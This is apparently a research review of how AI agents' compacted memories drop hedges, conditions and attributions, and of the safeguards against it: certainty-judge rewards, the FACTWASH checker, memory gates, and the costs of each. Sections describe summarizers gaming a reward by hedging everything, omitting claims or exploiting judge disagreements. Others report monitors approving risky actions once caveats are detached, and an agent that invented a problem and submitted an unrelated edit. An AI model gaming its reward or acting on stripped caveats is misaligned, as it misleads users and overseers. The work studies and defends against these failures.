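Those studies didn't look at rewriting, so they don't establish this. Models may also have picked up the conventions of science journalism, which often strips hedges, and of radiology reports, which use them carefully. Belem and colleagues tested one other explanation, that a model strengthens the claims it already believes. They asked the models for their own view of each scientific claim and found that it barely correlated with how the rewrites had changed the claim's certainty (a rank correlation of about −0.1).

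Training a summarizer on whether the agent finishes its task may not help. Salle and colleagues found that agents can lose the user's constraints and still score about as well on long coding tasks, so this reward would barely fall when constraints are lost. Scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval would be similarly poor rewards, because a summarizer could earn nearly full marks after dropping a hedge and writing "the March backup is incomplete". Dropping the hedge might even raise its score slightly by leaving room for another fact.

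Belem et al. suggest training models on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalizing rewrites that don't, but they didn't test either approach. Kwon et al., Zhan et al. and Wang et al. changed prompts or added components, but none of them trained a writer model to keep its hedges, so their results can't show how well such training would work for agent memory.

### A reward based on a certainty judge

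Data for such training exists. To test their judge, Belem and colleagues had two models make minimal edits to 400 scientific findings, usually changing two to four words, to make each sound either more certain or less certain while keeping its meaning. After filtering, they had almost 800 edited sentences of each kind. A trainer could use similar sets to pair a faithful rewrite of a remark with a distorted one and train a model to prefer the faithful one. For the server note, the faithful rewrite might be "Priya thinks the March backup may be incomplete" and the distorted one "Priya found that the March backup is incomplete".

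Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own summaries and receives a score for each, would need a formula. Suppose a source text contains n claims that matter. The judge gives each claim that the summary keeps a score s between −2 (clearly less certain than the original) and 2 (clearly more certain), and m claims are missing altogether. A simple reward would be

R = Q − λ · (sum of |s| over the kept claims) / n − μ · m / n

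where Q measures how useful the summary is for the task, and λ and μ set the weight of each penalty. The judge would run only during training, so the finished summarizer would cost no more to use. It would need the same matching of claims that Belem and colleagues used for abstracts, which is the part of their method with the least validation.

The formula needs the absolute value |s| because, with s itself, a summary that overstated one claim and understated another would have no penalty. The certainty instruction produced roughly this pattern in Belem's tests, where increases and decreases in certainty balanced out but about 40% of the rewrites were still wrong.

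### How a model could game the reward

If a trainer penalized only positive scores, which mark overstatement, the easiest way for a summarizer to avoid a penalty would be to hedge everything. "The user may not want the old server deleted" doesn't overstate anything, but it turns a clear instruction into a guess. Readers would either ignore it or ask about every step, much as Kwon's agents escalated every request when told to distrust a correct memory. Llama's tendency to weaken medical findings shows that some models over-hedge even without a reward for it. To catch this, the training set needs plenty of well-supported statements that should stay unhedged.

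A summarizer can also avoid a penalty by leaving claims out. GPT-5.5 avoided every upgrade this way with one of Zhan's prompts. In the formula above, the penalty is μ/n for omitting a claim and λ|s|/n for distorting it, so omission has the smaller penalty whenever μ is smaller than λ|s|. If μ is too large, the summarizer will keep trivial claims to avoid the omission penalty, and the summary will grow.

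The judge's errors would also shape what the model learns. In Belem's news-rewriting test, the judge's two answers favoured opposite texts in 10–18% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, reviewed such conflicts and could not resolve about a third of them. Since the scoring treats pairs with conflicting answers as unchanged, a summarizer could be rewarded for wording that produces such conflicts rather than for preserving certainty.

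A more basic difficulty is that the judge measures how a sentence sounds to a reader of English, while an agent may respond to it differently. A summarizer that replaced "may" with "reportedly" might satisfy the judge and still lead most of Kwon's agents to grant access. A reward could avoid this by scoring what a reader model does. For example, a writer model could be rewarded only when the reader acted correctly after both versions of a paired history from AuthMem-Bench. A writer that hedged everything or stored nothing would then fail on the history where the agent should act.

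Such a reward needs scenarios with a known right answer, which are much harder to produce than pairs of sentences. It could also teach the writer to suit only one reader model. Because models respond so differently to phrases such as "I heard", a trainer would have to score each memory with several reader models and test on others not used in training.

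## Checking stored memories against their sources

Better prompts make a writer model drop fewer qualifiers, but it still drops some. A developer can add a check that compares each new memory with the conversation it came from, so that the system can repair, reject or flag a faulty memory before an agent acts on it.

### Why comparing the words is not enough

Comparing a memory's wording with its source is an unreliable check, because even a faithful memory uses different words. "Priya suspects last month's copy has gaps" shares only Priya's name with the server note, yet it keeps the doubt and attributes it to her. "The March backup is incomplete" repeats the user's words almost exactly but omits both the doubt and its source. Comparing embeddings doesn't solve the problem, since Yadav found that a contradiction can be as similar to the original sentence as a faithful rewording is.

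Searching for a particular warning word can also overcount lost warnings. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) had five small open-weight models compress notes in which a claim that an action was authorized was marked "unverified". The marker was missing from 60% to 100% of the compressed notes, depending on the model. Two other models judged the notes by meaning and found the doubt missing from 36% to 90%. Some of the other notes expressed the doubt in different words.

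A caveat that survives summarization also has to stay attached to the claim it qualifies. Hu tested this with monitors, which are models that approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. When a better summarizer replaced a weak one, the caveat about missing verification survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%. The monitors still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions, compared with at most 4% when the caveat stood directly before the claim. The summaries often stated the authorization as the main point and put "Verification not available" in a separate sentence at the end.

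A useful check has to find the source passage for each stored claim and compare the claim's qualifiers in the memory with those in the source.

### The server note in one check

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes an open-source program that does both steps with word lists and no language model. For each stored sentence, it finds the source sentence that shares the most content words (words such as "backup" rather than "the" or "is"). The overlap must reach 0.25, roughly a quarter of the words. The program then looks for qualifiers in the source that are missing from the memory.

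Suppose the memory is "The March backup is incomplete". All three content words appear in the server note, so the program matches the two. It finds "may" in the note but no hedge in the memory, so it reports a lost hedge. It might also report a lost attribution if its list includes "Priya thinks".

If the memory also contains "Re-run the backup, then delete the old server", the program matches this sentence to the same note and finds "don't delete", the opposite of what the memory records. But because the note is a single sentence, the program might also apply "don't" to the claim about the backup and wrongly report that the user had denied it. Kwon found errors of this kind when the program read negations from neighbouring sentences, and limited it to the matched sentence, but that doesn't help when one sentence contains two claims.

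The program cannot check the faithful paraphrase about last month's copy at all, because it shares only one of about six content words with the note, which is too few for a match.

### Seven checks and five verdicts

FACTWASH has seven checks. The examples in the table are invented.

| Check | What it flags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | The memory asserts what the source denied | "don't delete the server" becomes "delete the server" |
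| Condition | An "if" is gone | "delete it if the backup is sound" becomes "delete it" |
| Hedge | The source was tentative and the memory is flat | "may be incomplete" becomes "is incomplete" |
| Attribution | The speaker is gone | "Priya said the backup failed" becomes "the backup failed" |
| Temporal | The date is gone | "incomplete as of 2 April" becomes "incomplete" |
| Brittle | A result remains without the figures behind it | "412 of 430 files copied, so 18 missing" becomes "18 files missing" |
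| Truncated | A total no longer matches the items listed | One of three expenses is gone, but the old total remains |

The program combines the results into one of five verdicts. "Pass" and "pass with flags" let the memory through. "Rewrite" means the memory can still be repaired, for instance by restoring a hedge, and the system should store the repaired text or hold the memory for review. "Reject" means the memory's basis is gone, so nobody could correct it later. "Uncheckable" means no source sentence matched, and Kwon advises keeping such a memory but marking it as unverified. Treating it as a pass would give the agent the kind of false assurance the program is supposed to prevent.

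A language model can optionally write the repair, which then has to pass the same checks. A later compression can still undo the repair, as happened in Kwon's repair pilot.

The hedge check tests only whether the memory still has a hedge, so a change from "may be incomplete" to "appears incomplete" would probably pass. So would a change to "reportedly incomplete", even though most of Kwon's agents treated that wording as plain fact. Detecting a change in the degree of certainty requires something like the pairwise certainty judge that Belem and colleagues built. FACTWASH also cannot detect when a memory broadens a permission, as when "Alice can access the test server" becomes "Alice has server access". Checking for missing descriptive words could catch such changes, but it would also flag 86 of the 89 memories that should have passed.

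### Which qualifiers a word list can find

English has fairly few explicit words for negation, so a list of them can be nearly complete. People can express doubt or credit a source in far more ways. Kwon therefore predicted that word lists would work for negation but fall short for hedges and attributions, and tested this on sentences other researchers had annotated for other purposes. In the next table, precision is the share of the program's detections that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' examples that the program found.

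| Type of wording | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 89% | 94% |
| Conditionals | 61% | 67% |
| Hedges | 89% | 66% |
| Attribution | 91% | 49% |

The list's recall was near half for attributions and about two thirds for hedges, although the paper describes both as near half.

Adding more words helped less than it first seemed to. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions and added forty terms to catch them, which raised recall on that set from 25% to 92%. On a similar set written afterwards, recall was 14%, and three more rounds of additions raised it only to 29%. Phrases such as "my sense is" and "scuttlebutt" were still missed, and "I wouldn't bet on the March backup" might be too.

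These tests only measure whether the program recognizes certain wording in a single sentence. On 44 real memories, 20 of which a person judged misleading, the full program found 95% of the misleading ones, and 73% of its flags were correct. Kwon also used these memories to choose the program's overlap threshold, so the result may be too favourable. On news summaries, the program blocked 37.5% of the sentences that three human annotators all found faultless. One reason is that a news summary can drop "according to the AP" without harm, but a memory that drops it may mislead the agent.

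The word-list checks make no model calls and run on the developer's own machine, so they add no tokens.

### What was wrong with the bad memories

Kwon wanted to measure how often qualifiers go missing in practice, but no public collection of real memories was large enough. The study therefore used Enron email threads that contained quoted or forwarded text. A model with an ordinary extraction prompt turned them into 1,415 candidate memories. Kwon drew 300, half of which the program had flagged, and labelled 101 without seeing which ones those were. Of the 101, 94 were usable, and 29 of those were bad.

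Only two of the 29 (7%) had lost a qualifier or part of a claim's scope. In the other 27, the model had invented or inferred something. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report, and the model stored "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". Of 20 bad memories from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost a qualifier.

Both percentages are shares of the bad memories. Kwon's labelled-field paper restates them as if they were shares of all memories, which makes the loss sound far more common than the data show. The 55% is also an upper limit for conversations of this kind, because every source contained hearsay to lose. The difference between the two settings is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005), but Kwon labelled the conversations earlier and under a different procedure, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The labels are also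 noisy. When Kwon relabelled 40 of the email memories, 28 labels stayed the same.

Only about 16 of the 47 email memories that the check flagged (34%) were bad. Business emails mostly contain claims that nobody disputes, so leaving out "he said" rarely misleads anyone. Only two bad memories in the whole sample had lost a qualifier, so most of those 16 were bad for some other reason.

The seven checks cannot reliably catch invented claims because they start from the source and look for information missing from the memory. The email to Lynn and Steve, for example, contained no claim that they worked together, so there was no hedge for the checks to find missing.

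FACTWASH has an optional detector that checks stored sentences against the source, using one language model call per sentence. The model answers "supported", "unsupported" or "cannot tell". It must quote the source for either of the first two answers, and the program discards answers whose quotations it cannot find there. On the email memories, 8 of the detector's 14 flags were correct (57%), and it found 8 of the 27 invented or inferred claims (30%). With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 16% to 48%.

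In a small test on mem0, the main checks flagged 5 of 8 memories that came from hedged hearsay. One source began "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access", and mem0 stored that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". The main checks can flag the loss of "Rumor has it", while the detector handles the dates. The detector flagged 8 of 13 memories in this test, but in five of those eight, mem0 had only replaced a word such as "yesterday" with a date, which is often an improvement.

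### Letting a model judge the pair

Instead of using word lists, a developer could ask a language model whether a memory would mislead a later reader. Kwon tried this on the same 44 real memories. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 30% of the misleading ones and Claude Sonnet 5 found 50%, compared with 95% for the word-list program, although nearly all of the models' flags were correct. In the cases they missed, the models often correctly explained that the memory preserved the core fact, but they had been asked to judge whether it would mislead, which also depended on whether it preserved the doubt. On deliberately unusual phrasings, Haiku found 92% and the program found 58%. Kwon tested only one prompt, and a prompt that asked specifically about certainty and sources might do better.

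FACTWASH gives a model, which Kwon calls a witness, a narrower task than comparing the two texts. The witness reads a single sentence and reports whether it contains a hedge or an attribution, quoting the exact words. In a test on 200 sentences for each type, this raised recall from 62% to 79% for hedges and from 45% to 60% for attributions, with about the same precision.

The released program doesn't benefit from that extra recall, because its witness can only soften verdicts from the word lists. When Kwon let it raise new objections to real memories, all three it raised were wrong. When limited to softening verdicts, it removes false alarms and costs about one cent per hundred memories, because it runs only on the flagged ones.

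### When the evidence is somewhere else

FACTWASH assumes that a single passage supports each claim. In a long conversation, the user might mention the March backup on Monday, name Priya as the person checking it on Tuesday, and describe her doubts on Wednesday. If a memory correctly combines all three, checking it against Wednesday's message alone would wrongly mark it as unsupported.

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured how often the passages that a model cites for a memory fail to support it. They collected 400 memories that models had written from two sets of long conversations. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the memories in one set and 51.0% in the other. Liu and Zhao then used a keyword search to add up to 12 passages from earlier in the conversation. With these added, about 60% of the memories that had seemed unsupported were supported.

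Reading more of the history can also reveal an error. In one conversation, Tim said he was learning the violin and later said he had been playing the piano again for about four months. The memory recorded that he had been learning the violin for four months. The cited passages seemed to support this, but the wider history did not. In another case, a user aspired to set up a sports academy, but the memory recorded that the user "is actively building" one. The server note could change in the same way, from "Priya will check the backup" to "Priya is checking the backup".

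Liu and Zhao then tested whether three open-weight models could act as gatekeepers, admitting supported memories and rejecting the rest. Of the 391 memories with a settled label, 78 were unsupported. The itemized check in the table gave the model a list of everything that had to be true for the memory to be correct, including who did what, when, and whether it had happened yet.

| Model | Evidence and method | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories admitted |
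|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Cited passages | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Wider history, itemized | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cited passages | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wider history, itemized | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cited passages | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
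| Llama 3.3 70B | Wider history, itemized | 88.5% | 97.4% |

All of these gates are weak. About 20% of the memories were unsupported before any check. After the itemized check, the figures imply that about 17% were still unsupported with Qwen, 14% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. Two other models supplied the reference labels, and a third settled disagreements. People who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with 96% of them. There is no separate figure for memories whose only fault was that they dropped a hedge from the source.

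With Gemma and Llama, using the wider history let in more unsupported memories as well as more supported ones. A controlled test with Qwen suggests why. The model accepted a false claim in 65% to 88% of cases when the evidence contained each part of the claim but not the link between them, and in at most about 10% when irrelevant text of the same length replaced those parts. So a gate that finds several messages about the March backup, the old server and the clean-up might accept "delete the server once the backup has been re-run", even though none of the messages contained that condition.

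Splitting a memory into separate facts can make this worse, because the link between the facts then goes unchecked. On 512 constructed memories, Qwen found 60.8% of the unsupported links when it judged each memory as a whole, but only 16.5% when it judged the facts one by one. Gemma's detection rate fell from 93.7% to zero. For a memory that contains "until", a fact-by-fact check could approve both the deletion and Priya's confirmation without testing whether one depends on the other.

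### More checks, fewer good memories

Liu and Zhao found that giving a gate a longer list of things to check can make it reject sound memories. They took supported memories and added two or four details to the list, all of which they knew to be true, without changing the memory or the evidence. With four added details, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, although its underlying score fell for almost every memory.

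The test may exaggerate the problem. The added details came from other memories of the same conversation, but the printed prompt for itemized checks presents the listed items as claims in the memory being checked. If the test used that prompt, a careful model could have answered "no" because the memory contained no such claim. Even so, a designer who wants to check every memory's source, date, certainty and condition should first test that list on memories known to be correct.

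Rejecting a good memory is harmful. In a test with questions that depended on one memory, removing that memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99 percentage points, and replacing it with a distorted version raised the rate by 84 to 93 points.

Detailed checks can also require more calls and tokens. Judging the 512 constructed memories as wholes took 512 calls and about 202,000 input tokens, or roughly 390 per memory. Scoring each listed item separately took 1,106 calls and about 436,000 tokens. With Qwen, scoring items separately found fewer than half as many unsupported links as judging whole memories (29.1% against 60.8%).

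Checking a memory once isn't enough if the agent later rewrites it. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated consolidation and counted changes in whether a memory presented an event as planned, uncertain or real. When Gemma wrote the memories, such changes affected 15.8% of them at extraction and 78.1% by the fourth round. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so repetition may not explain the whole increase, but it would be prudent to check every rewrite against the original conversation.

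### Five ratings from the same model

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, rely on repetition instead of a longer list. Their gate shows a model the proposed memory m and some context c, asks how strongly the context supports the memory on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeats the question five times. It admits the memory if the average is at least 0.7:

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5 ≥ 0.7

where each s is one rating. To test the gate, Zhang and Li planted errors by changing one concrete detail, so that "Caroline moved from Sweden" might become "Caroline moved from Germany". Half of the proposed memories were false, so admitting everything would give a precision of 50%. The table shows the share of admitted memories that were correct (precision) and the share of correct memories that the gate admitted (recall).

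| Model | Long conversations: precision | Long conversations: recall | Shorter conversations: precision | Shorter conversations: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.9% | 58% | 63.3% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.1% | 60% | 73.1% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.3% | 52% | 60.0% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 68% | 67.9% | 93% |

The gate helped in every case, but on long conversations it discarded 32% to 48% of the correct memories. The tests were small, with 50 pairs of true and false statements for the long conversations and 41 for the shorter ones. On short synthetic texts, precision was between 86% and nearly 100% with full recall, though Zhang and Li treat these results as an upper limit.

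None of this shows that the gate would detect a missing hedge. The planted errors changed details such as names, numbers and dates, and the prompt that produced them told the model not to add words such as "allegedly". No pair differed only in certainty. Given the server note and "The March backup is incomplete", the model might rate the support at 0.8 because the note is about that backup and that problem, and it might well give the same rating five times. Agreement between ratings shows that the answer is stable, and a model that misses "may" once will probably miss it again. In the synthetic test, going from one rating to ten raised Qwen's precision only from 93.1% to 94.4%.

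If the model rated the support at 0.5 instead, the gate would reject the memory, and Priya's warning would be lost. FACTWASH's "rewrite" verdict is more useful here because it lets the system restore the doubt.

It is safer to compare new memories with the original conversation turns than with stored memories. In the conversation tests, the gate took its context from the agent's stored memories, where the researchers had already put the correct facts. If a stored memory had lost its hedge, it would support a new one with the same fault. A gate that rejects whatever contradicts the store could also reject a genuine update, such as a message that the March backup is complete after all.

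Five ratings took 264 to 363 milliseconds per memory. A faster version, which reads the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" in a single pass, took 23 to 28 milliseconds. With all four models, however, it let through more false memories from the long conversations.

### One author, few outside tests

FACTWASH, the labelled-field study and the access-control study all come from Alex Kwon, an independent researcher. FACTWASH takes its hearsay setting from the access-control study, and the labelled-field study uses FACTWASH as its scoring program that runs without a language model. An oversight in how Kwon imagines hearsay, or in the word lists, could therefore affect all three. Kwon was also the only person who labelled the email memories. But Kwon is unusually open about errors in the work, and the papers list claims that Kwon has since withdrawn.

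Zhan's and Belem's teams separately found the same kind of loss by other methods. Hu's tests are the closest to the access-control study. Removing the words that marked an authorization as an unverified assertion raised approval of risky actions from 5% to 60% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B. Several other models approved most of the actions even with the marker, much as some of Kwon's agents ignored an "unverified" tag. Most of the models Hu tested are small and fairly old.

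Nobody in these studies ran FACTWASH or relabelled its corpus, so none of them replicates it. Kwon reports that no outside user had yet tried the program on a memory store Kwon had not built. A replication would be cheap to start. The code is public and rebuilds the email memories from the Enron archive, and the model calls for all the experiments cost little more than a dollar. The labelling would take longer and need at least two people who had no part in writing the checks.

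## What the safeguards cost in context length and model calls

The studies of these safeguards measured different systems on different histories, so comparing the context length and model calls they require takes an estimate. Suppose the context of the agent moving files to the new server reaches 100,000 tokens, and the system compacts its history. Over the agent's next 100 model calls, its context grows back to 100,000 tokens.

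### A budget for one session

The estimate uses these figures, some published and some assumed:

- Every call costs Fable 5's $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, even where a cheaper model would do.
- The summary takes 500 tokens, within the range that Wang and colleagues measured.
- The session has nine user messages, the average in their tool-use histories. The register's small model reads 1,000 tokens for each (assumed), and the register grows to ten entries of 40 tokens (assumed).
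- The writer stores 16 claims, the most that one of the prompts from Zhan and colleagues allows per conversation. A bare claim takes 20 tokens (assumed). A claim with all four of Kwon's fields takes 40, estimated from the 115-character average of Kwon's slightly shorter records.
- Authority labels take 5 tokens per claim, plus 200 for the rules (assumed). The labelling call rereads the whole session and writes 10 tokens per claim (assumed).
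- The agent searches the old turns before five risky actions (assumed) and reads 2,127 tokens each time, the average for An's chunks.
- Checking a memory takes one call and 390 tokens, as in Liu and Zhao's tests on constructed memories.

Each row below the first shows what a safeguard adds to the plain summary.

| Safeguard | Stored tokens | Context tokens per later call | Tokens used at writing | Extra calls | Cost at writing | Cost of rereading over 100 calls |
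|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 500 | 500 | 100,500 | 1 | $1.03 | $0.50 |
| Constraint register | 400 | 400 | 9,400 | 9 | $0.11 | $0.40 |
| Labelled fields | 640 | 640 | 640 | 0 | $0.03 | $0.64 |
| Authority labels | 400 | 600 | 100,800 | 1 | $1.03 | $0.60 |
| Retrieved chunks | 100,000 | 2,127, on five calls only | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0.11 |
| Check on every write | 0 | 0 | 6,240 | 16 | $0.06 | $0 |

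For the register, the small model reads 9 × 1,000 tokens for $0.09 and writes 400 for $0.02. The main model then rereads those 400 tokens on each of 100 calls, which adds $0.40. For the authority labels, the writer produces 16 × 20 = 320 tokens of claims, and the labelling model reads the claims and the session and writes 160 tokens. The labels cost $1.03, almost all of it for reading the session a second time.

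All five safeguards together add about $3, which is small compared with the cost of the agent's ordinary work. The agent's context averages 50,000 tokens over the 100 calls, so it reads about 5 million tokens, which would cost $50 at full price.

The register's row is the least certain, because Wang and colleagues report how long the small model takes but not how many tokens it reads. The total also depends heavily on the number of user messages. In a chat with 257 messages, the small model would read almost the whole conversation once, and its own prompt and the register 257 times. If the prompt and register together take 500 tokens, the total is 100,000 + 257 × 500 = 228,500 tokens, or $2.29 at Fable 5's price. A model with 9 billion parameters would cost far less.

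Zhang and Li also report time rather than tokens for their check, which rates each memory five times. At 390 tokens per rating, checking 16 memories would take about 31,000 tokens. Rereading the full session for each memory would take 1.6 million tokens and cost $16, so a checker needs a way to find the relevant passage.

Labelled fields need no extra model call, but the user may have to wait for them. Tirmazi and colleagues put Fable 5's speed at about 65 output tokens per second, so 640 tokens take roughly ten seconds to generate.

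Retrieval is cheap only if the agent removes the chunks after each decision. If the five sets of chunks arrive at even intervals and stay in the context, the model rereads each about 50 times, and the cost rises from $0.11 to about $5.30. If the agent searches only after the model proposes a deletion, it also needs a second call, in which the model rereads its current context. Five such calls would add another 250,000 input tokens.

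### Cached computation

Providers reduce the cost of rereading by caching, which means they save the computation for the beginning of the input and reuse it on the next call if that part has not changed. According to *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price to read it again. If those rates apply to Fable 5, the agent's ordinary reading costs about $6 instead of $50.

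Caching also changes the relative cost of the safeguards. Rereading the register costs about 4 cents instead of 40, and the summary call can read the session from the cache for 10 cents. But a labelling call to a different model can't use the first model's cache, so it still costs about a dollar. Having the writer record message numbers instead would add 80 tokens (5 per claim) and require no extra call.

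The survey warns that shortening a context can raise the total cost, because changing early text invalidates the cached computation for everything after it. The effect depends on how much the agent removes. Suppose it deletes 20,000 tokens of tool output near the start of a 100,000-token context. The provider must process the remaining 80,000 tokens again, which costs $1.00 instead of 8 cents. Each later call saves only 2 cents, so the deletion pays for itself after 46 calls. Replacing the whole context with a 500-token summary costs about 13 cents and saves 10 cents per call, so it pays for itself after two calls.

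A system can trim old outputs after a long pause without losing a usable cache, because by then the cache has usually expired and the provider has to process everything again anyway. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from about 4,300 coding sessions in which the user's thinking time made up 92% of the total time. When a request came after an hour-long gap, the cache had almost always expired.

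### How early to compact

Context rot is another reason to keep a context short. In a test reported by the survey, where the question shares no words with the fact that answers it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o is an old model, and the survey notes that some models and tasks show little decline. Still, a few hundred tokens of labels affect context rot much less than the threshold at which the system compacts.

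Salle and colleagues varied that threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The table shows the average number of compactions per run.

| Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 tokens | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| 200,000 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 260,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 320,000 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 380,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Only GPT-5.3-Codex scored clearly worse with early compaction. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research, it scored 0.38 at the lowest compaction threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The test used three papers and two runs per setting. Two of the models accept about a million tokens, but the test never filled more than 38% of their context windows, so the results don't cover how they perform near their limit.

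Salle and colleagues report scores and compaction counts but not token use, so we have to estimate it. An agent that produces N tokens in total and compacts every T tokens writes about N/T summaries and reads T tokens for each, or about N tokens altogether, whatever the value of T. Ordinary calls read about T/2 tokens each, so halving T should roughly halve the tokens they read, which make up most of the total.

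This holds only if the agent does the same amount of work. Halving the threshold from 320,000 to 160,000 should about double the number of compactions, but the number rose nearly sixfold for GPT-5.4 and more than twentyfold for Codex. A few very long runs dominate the Codex average, and in those runs the agent spent most of its time repeating tests and rereading files. Early compaction can evidently be followed by a lot of repeated work, but the averages are too uncertain to estimate how much.

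Repeated early compaction also preserves fewer constraints than the result for a single compaction suggests. Wang and colleagues found that compacting at 10,000 tokens kept about 90% of constraints, but a 100,000-token session would need about ten such compactions. If each independently kept 90%, 35% (0.9¹⁰) would remain. A single compaction at 100,000 tokens kept 36% with the Pi prompt and gpt-oss-120b, so compacting early would preserve no more constraints.

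Losses are probably not independent, however. In ProgramBench, the first summary kept about 69% of the rules on average. If losses were independent at that rate, under 3% of the rules would remain by the tenth summary, but about 36% did. A rule that survives one summary seems more likely to survive the next. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so the trade-off over a whole session remains open, though the choice matters less with a register.

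Using a cheaper model to write the summary can also lower an agent's score. At the 160,000-token threshold, replacing each agent's own summaries with ones by Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 and Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. Opus 4.6's score didn't clearly change. Saving the full history to a file before each compaction, which needs no extra model call, didn't raise the scores of Opus or GPT-5.4, and Codex's fell to about 0.24. The scores measure task completion, so they don't show whether the file helped an agent recover a lost constraint.

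### Keeping whole messages instead of rewriting them

Yang and colleagues' system, ReCAP, shortens the history by selecting complete messages, so no writer model can remove a "may". It uses attention, the weights that a model computes to decide how much each token draws on earlier ones. The system works as follows:

1. After each turn, it gives every message in the current context a score based on how much attention the message received, and links messages that relied on one another. A tool call and its result count as one message.
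2. When the user makes a new request, it raises the scores of messages that share file names, function names or similar identifiers with the request.
3. It keeps every user message and the latest edit to each file, then adds the highest-scoring other messages until it reaches a budget, here 10% of the history.
4. It adds messages that the selected ones depended on, within a slightly larger budget.

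The full history stays in storage, so a message left out of one turn can return in the next. None of this needs a model call. Yang and colleagues compared this method with Codex-style summarization on SWE-Together, a set of 106 coding tasks with a simulated user. The figures are for Qwen3-Coder.

| Method | Task score | Average context | Tokens read and written per compaction | Time per compaction |
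|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 24.4 | 28,504 | 0 | 0 s |
| Summary | 28.7 | 5,239 | 71,927 | 7.67 s |
| ReCAP | 28.5 | 15,344 | 0 | 0.02 s |

ReCAP reduced the combined time for compaction and the start of the first reply by about 95%, but its context was about 10,000 tokens longer than the summary's on every call. At Fable 5's prices, the extra tokens would cancel out the initial cost saving after about seven calls, or about 60 if the provider cached the selected messages. With gpt-oss-20b, ReCAP's context was slightly shorter than the summary's, so it saved tokens throughout.

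Tirmazi and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, selecting items needs much more space than the best possible summary. This result doesn't show what writer models actually keep in their summaries.

The rule that protects user messages would keep the server note word for word. Yang and colleagues describe a session without that rule, in which the user asked the agent to analyse a software issue but not to implement anything. The selector dropped the request and kept the agent's short introduction. The agent then invented a different problem and submitted an unrelated edit. The rule doesn't protect an email from Priya, because it arrives as a tool result. The experiments also don't measure whether agents obey the constraints that ReCAP keeps.

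Keeping every user message adds little context when there are few messages. At an assumed 100 tokens each, nine messages add 900 tokens to every call, but 257 messages add 25,700. A register would be much shorter in the chat session, but it would let a model rewrite the instructions.

### Safeguards that share their costs

A plain summary, the register and 16 labelled records take up 500 + 400 + 640 = 1,540 tokens per call. Authority labels for the same records, and the rules for those labels, add another 280. The total of 1,820 tokens is less than 2% of a 100,000-token context.

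A message number on each record can serve several safeguards. It settles the authority label, gives a checker at least one source passage, and lets the agent open the source turn before a risky action. Opening that turn would take about 130 tokens if it fits in one of An's 512-character chunks, compared with 2,127 for a search. The agent still needs the search to find remarks that have no record. The studies tested these parts separately, so the savings are estimates.

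Storing the original text adds nothing to the context length unless the model reads it. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that answers from summaries and shows users the verbatim text when they ask what a memory is based on.

### Safeguards that interfere

Labelled records lose much of their value if a later compaction turns them back into free text. A program should therefore copy them unchanged, as it does the register, instead of letting the summarizer rewrite them. If every compaction adds 16 records, ten compactions add 6,400 tokens to every later call unless the system removes outdated records.

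The agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which operates a computer for a user, limits this growth by letting new notes replace old ones. It records facts, constraints and decisions with a note tool, and the system stores them separately from the history summary. The agent saves a note only when the main model calls the tool. If that takes a separate model call, the model also rereads its context, and reading 50,000 tokens from the cache costs about 5 cents.

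Checks designed for prose can also wrongly reject memories that use labelled fields. Kwon's word-list program passed only 5 of 10 labelled memories, although all ten had kept all four fields. It passed 7 of 10 when a model had compressed the same notes into ordinary sentences. A system that stores both forms needs a separate check for each.

The register can interfere with caching. If it is near the start of the context and the system adds an entry halfway through the session, the provider has to reprocess the 50,000 tokens after it, for about 63 cents instead of 5. The system can avoid this by waiting until the next compaction to add the entry, since the new instruction is still in the recent messages until then. It could also put the register at the end of every call. The cache would then cover everything before it, and only the register's 400 tokens would be charged at full price, which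 comes to 40 cents over 100 calls.
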